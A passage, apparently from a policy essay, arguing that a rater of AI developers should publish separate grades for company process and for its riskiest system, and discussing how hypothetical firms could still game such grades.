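In return, the rater would no longer have to defend a 20-point allowance or any other formula for weighing policies against products. Better process would always raise A's grade in the first column, even while its worst product stayed bad. Readers could also set their own limits. A school might refuse to buy from any developer with an F in the second column, while an investor might accept the F if the company had already announced a repair.

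Two grades would not stop the gaming, since Larkfield could still rename Wren or keep quiet about it to improve the second grade. Buyers would also learn little about products that fall between the two. *The Lake Wobegon Effect* (Teno and Ankuda, 2022) describes a health plan in Rhode Island whose rating came from 17 plans across five states, so local patients learned little about their own. A business thinking of buying Plover would learn as little from Larkfield's B+ and F, so the rater should also publish a grade for every system it has tested. It could let developers quote the company grade in advertisements only if they print the riskiest system's grade next to it in the same size.
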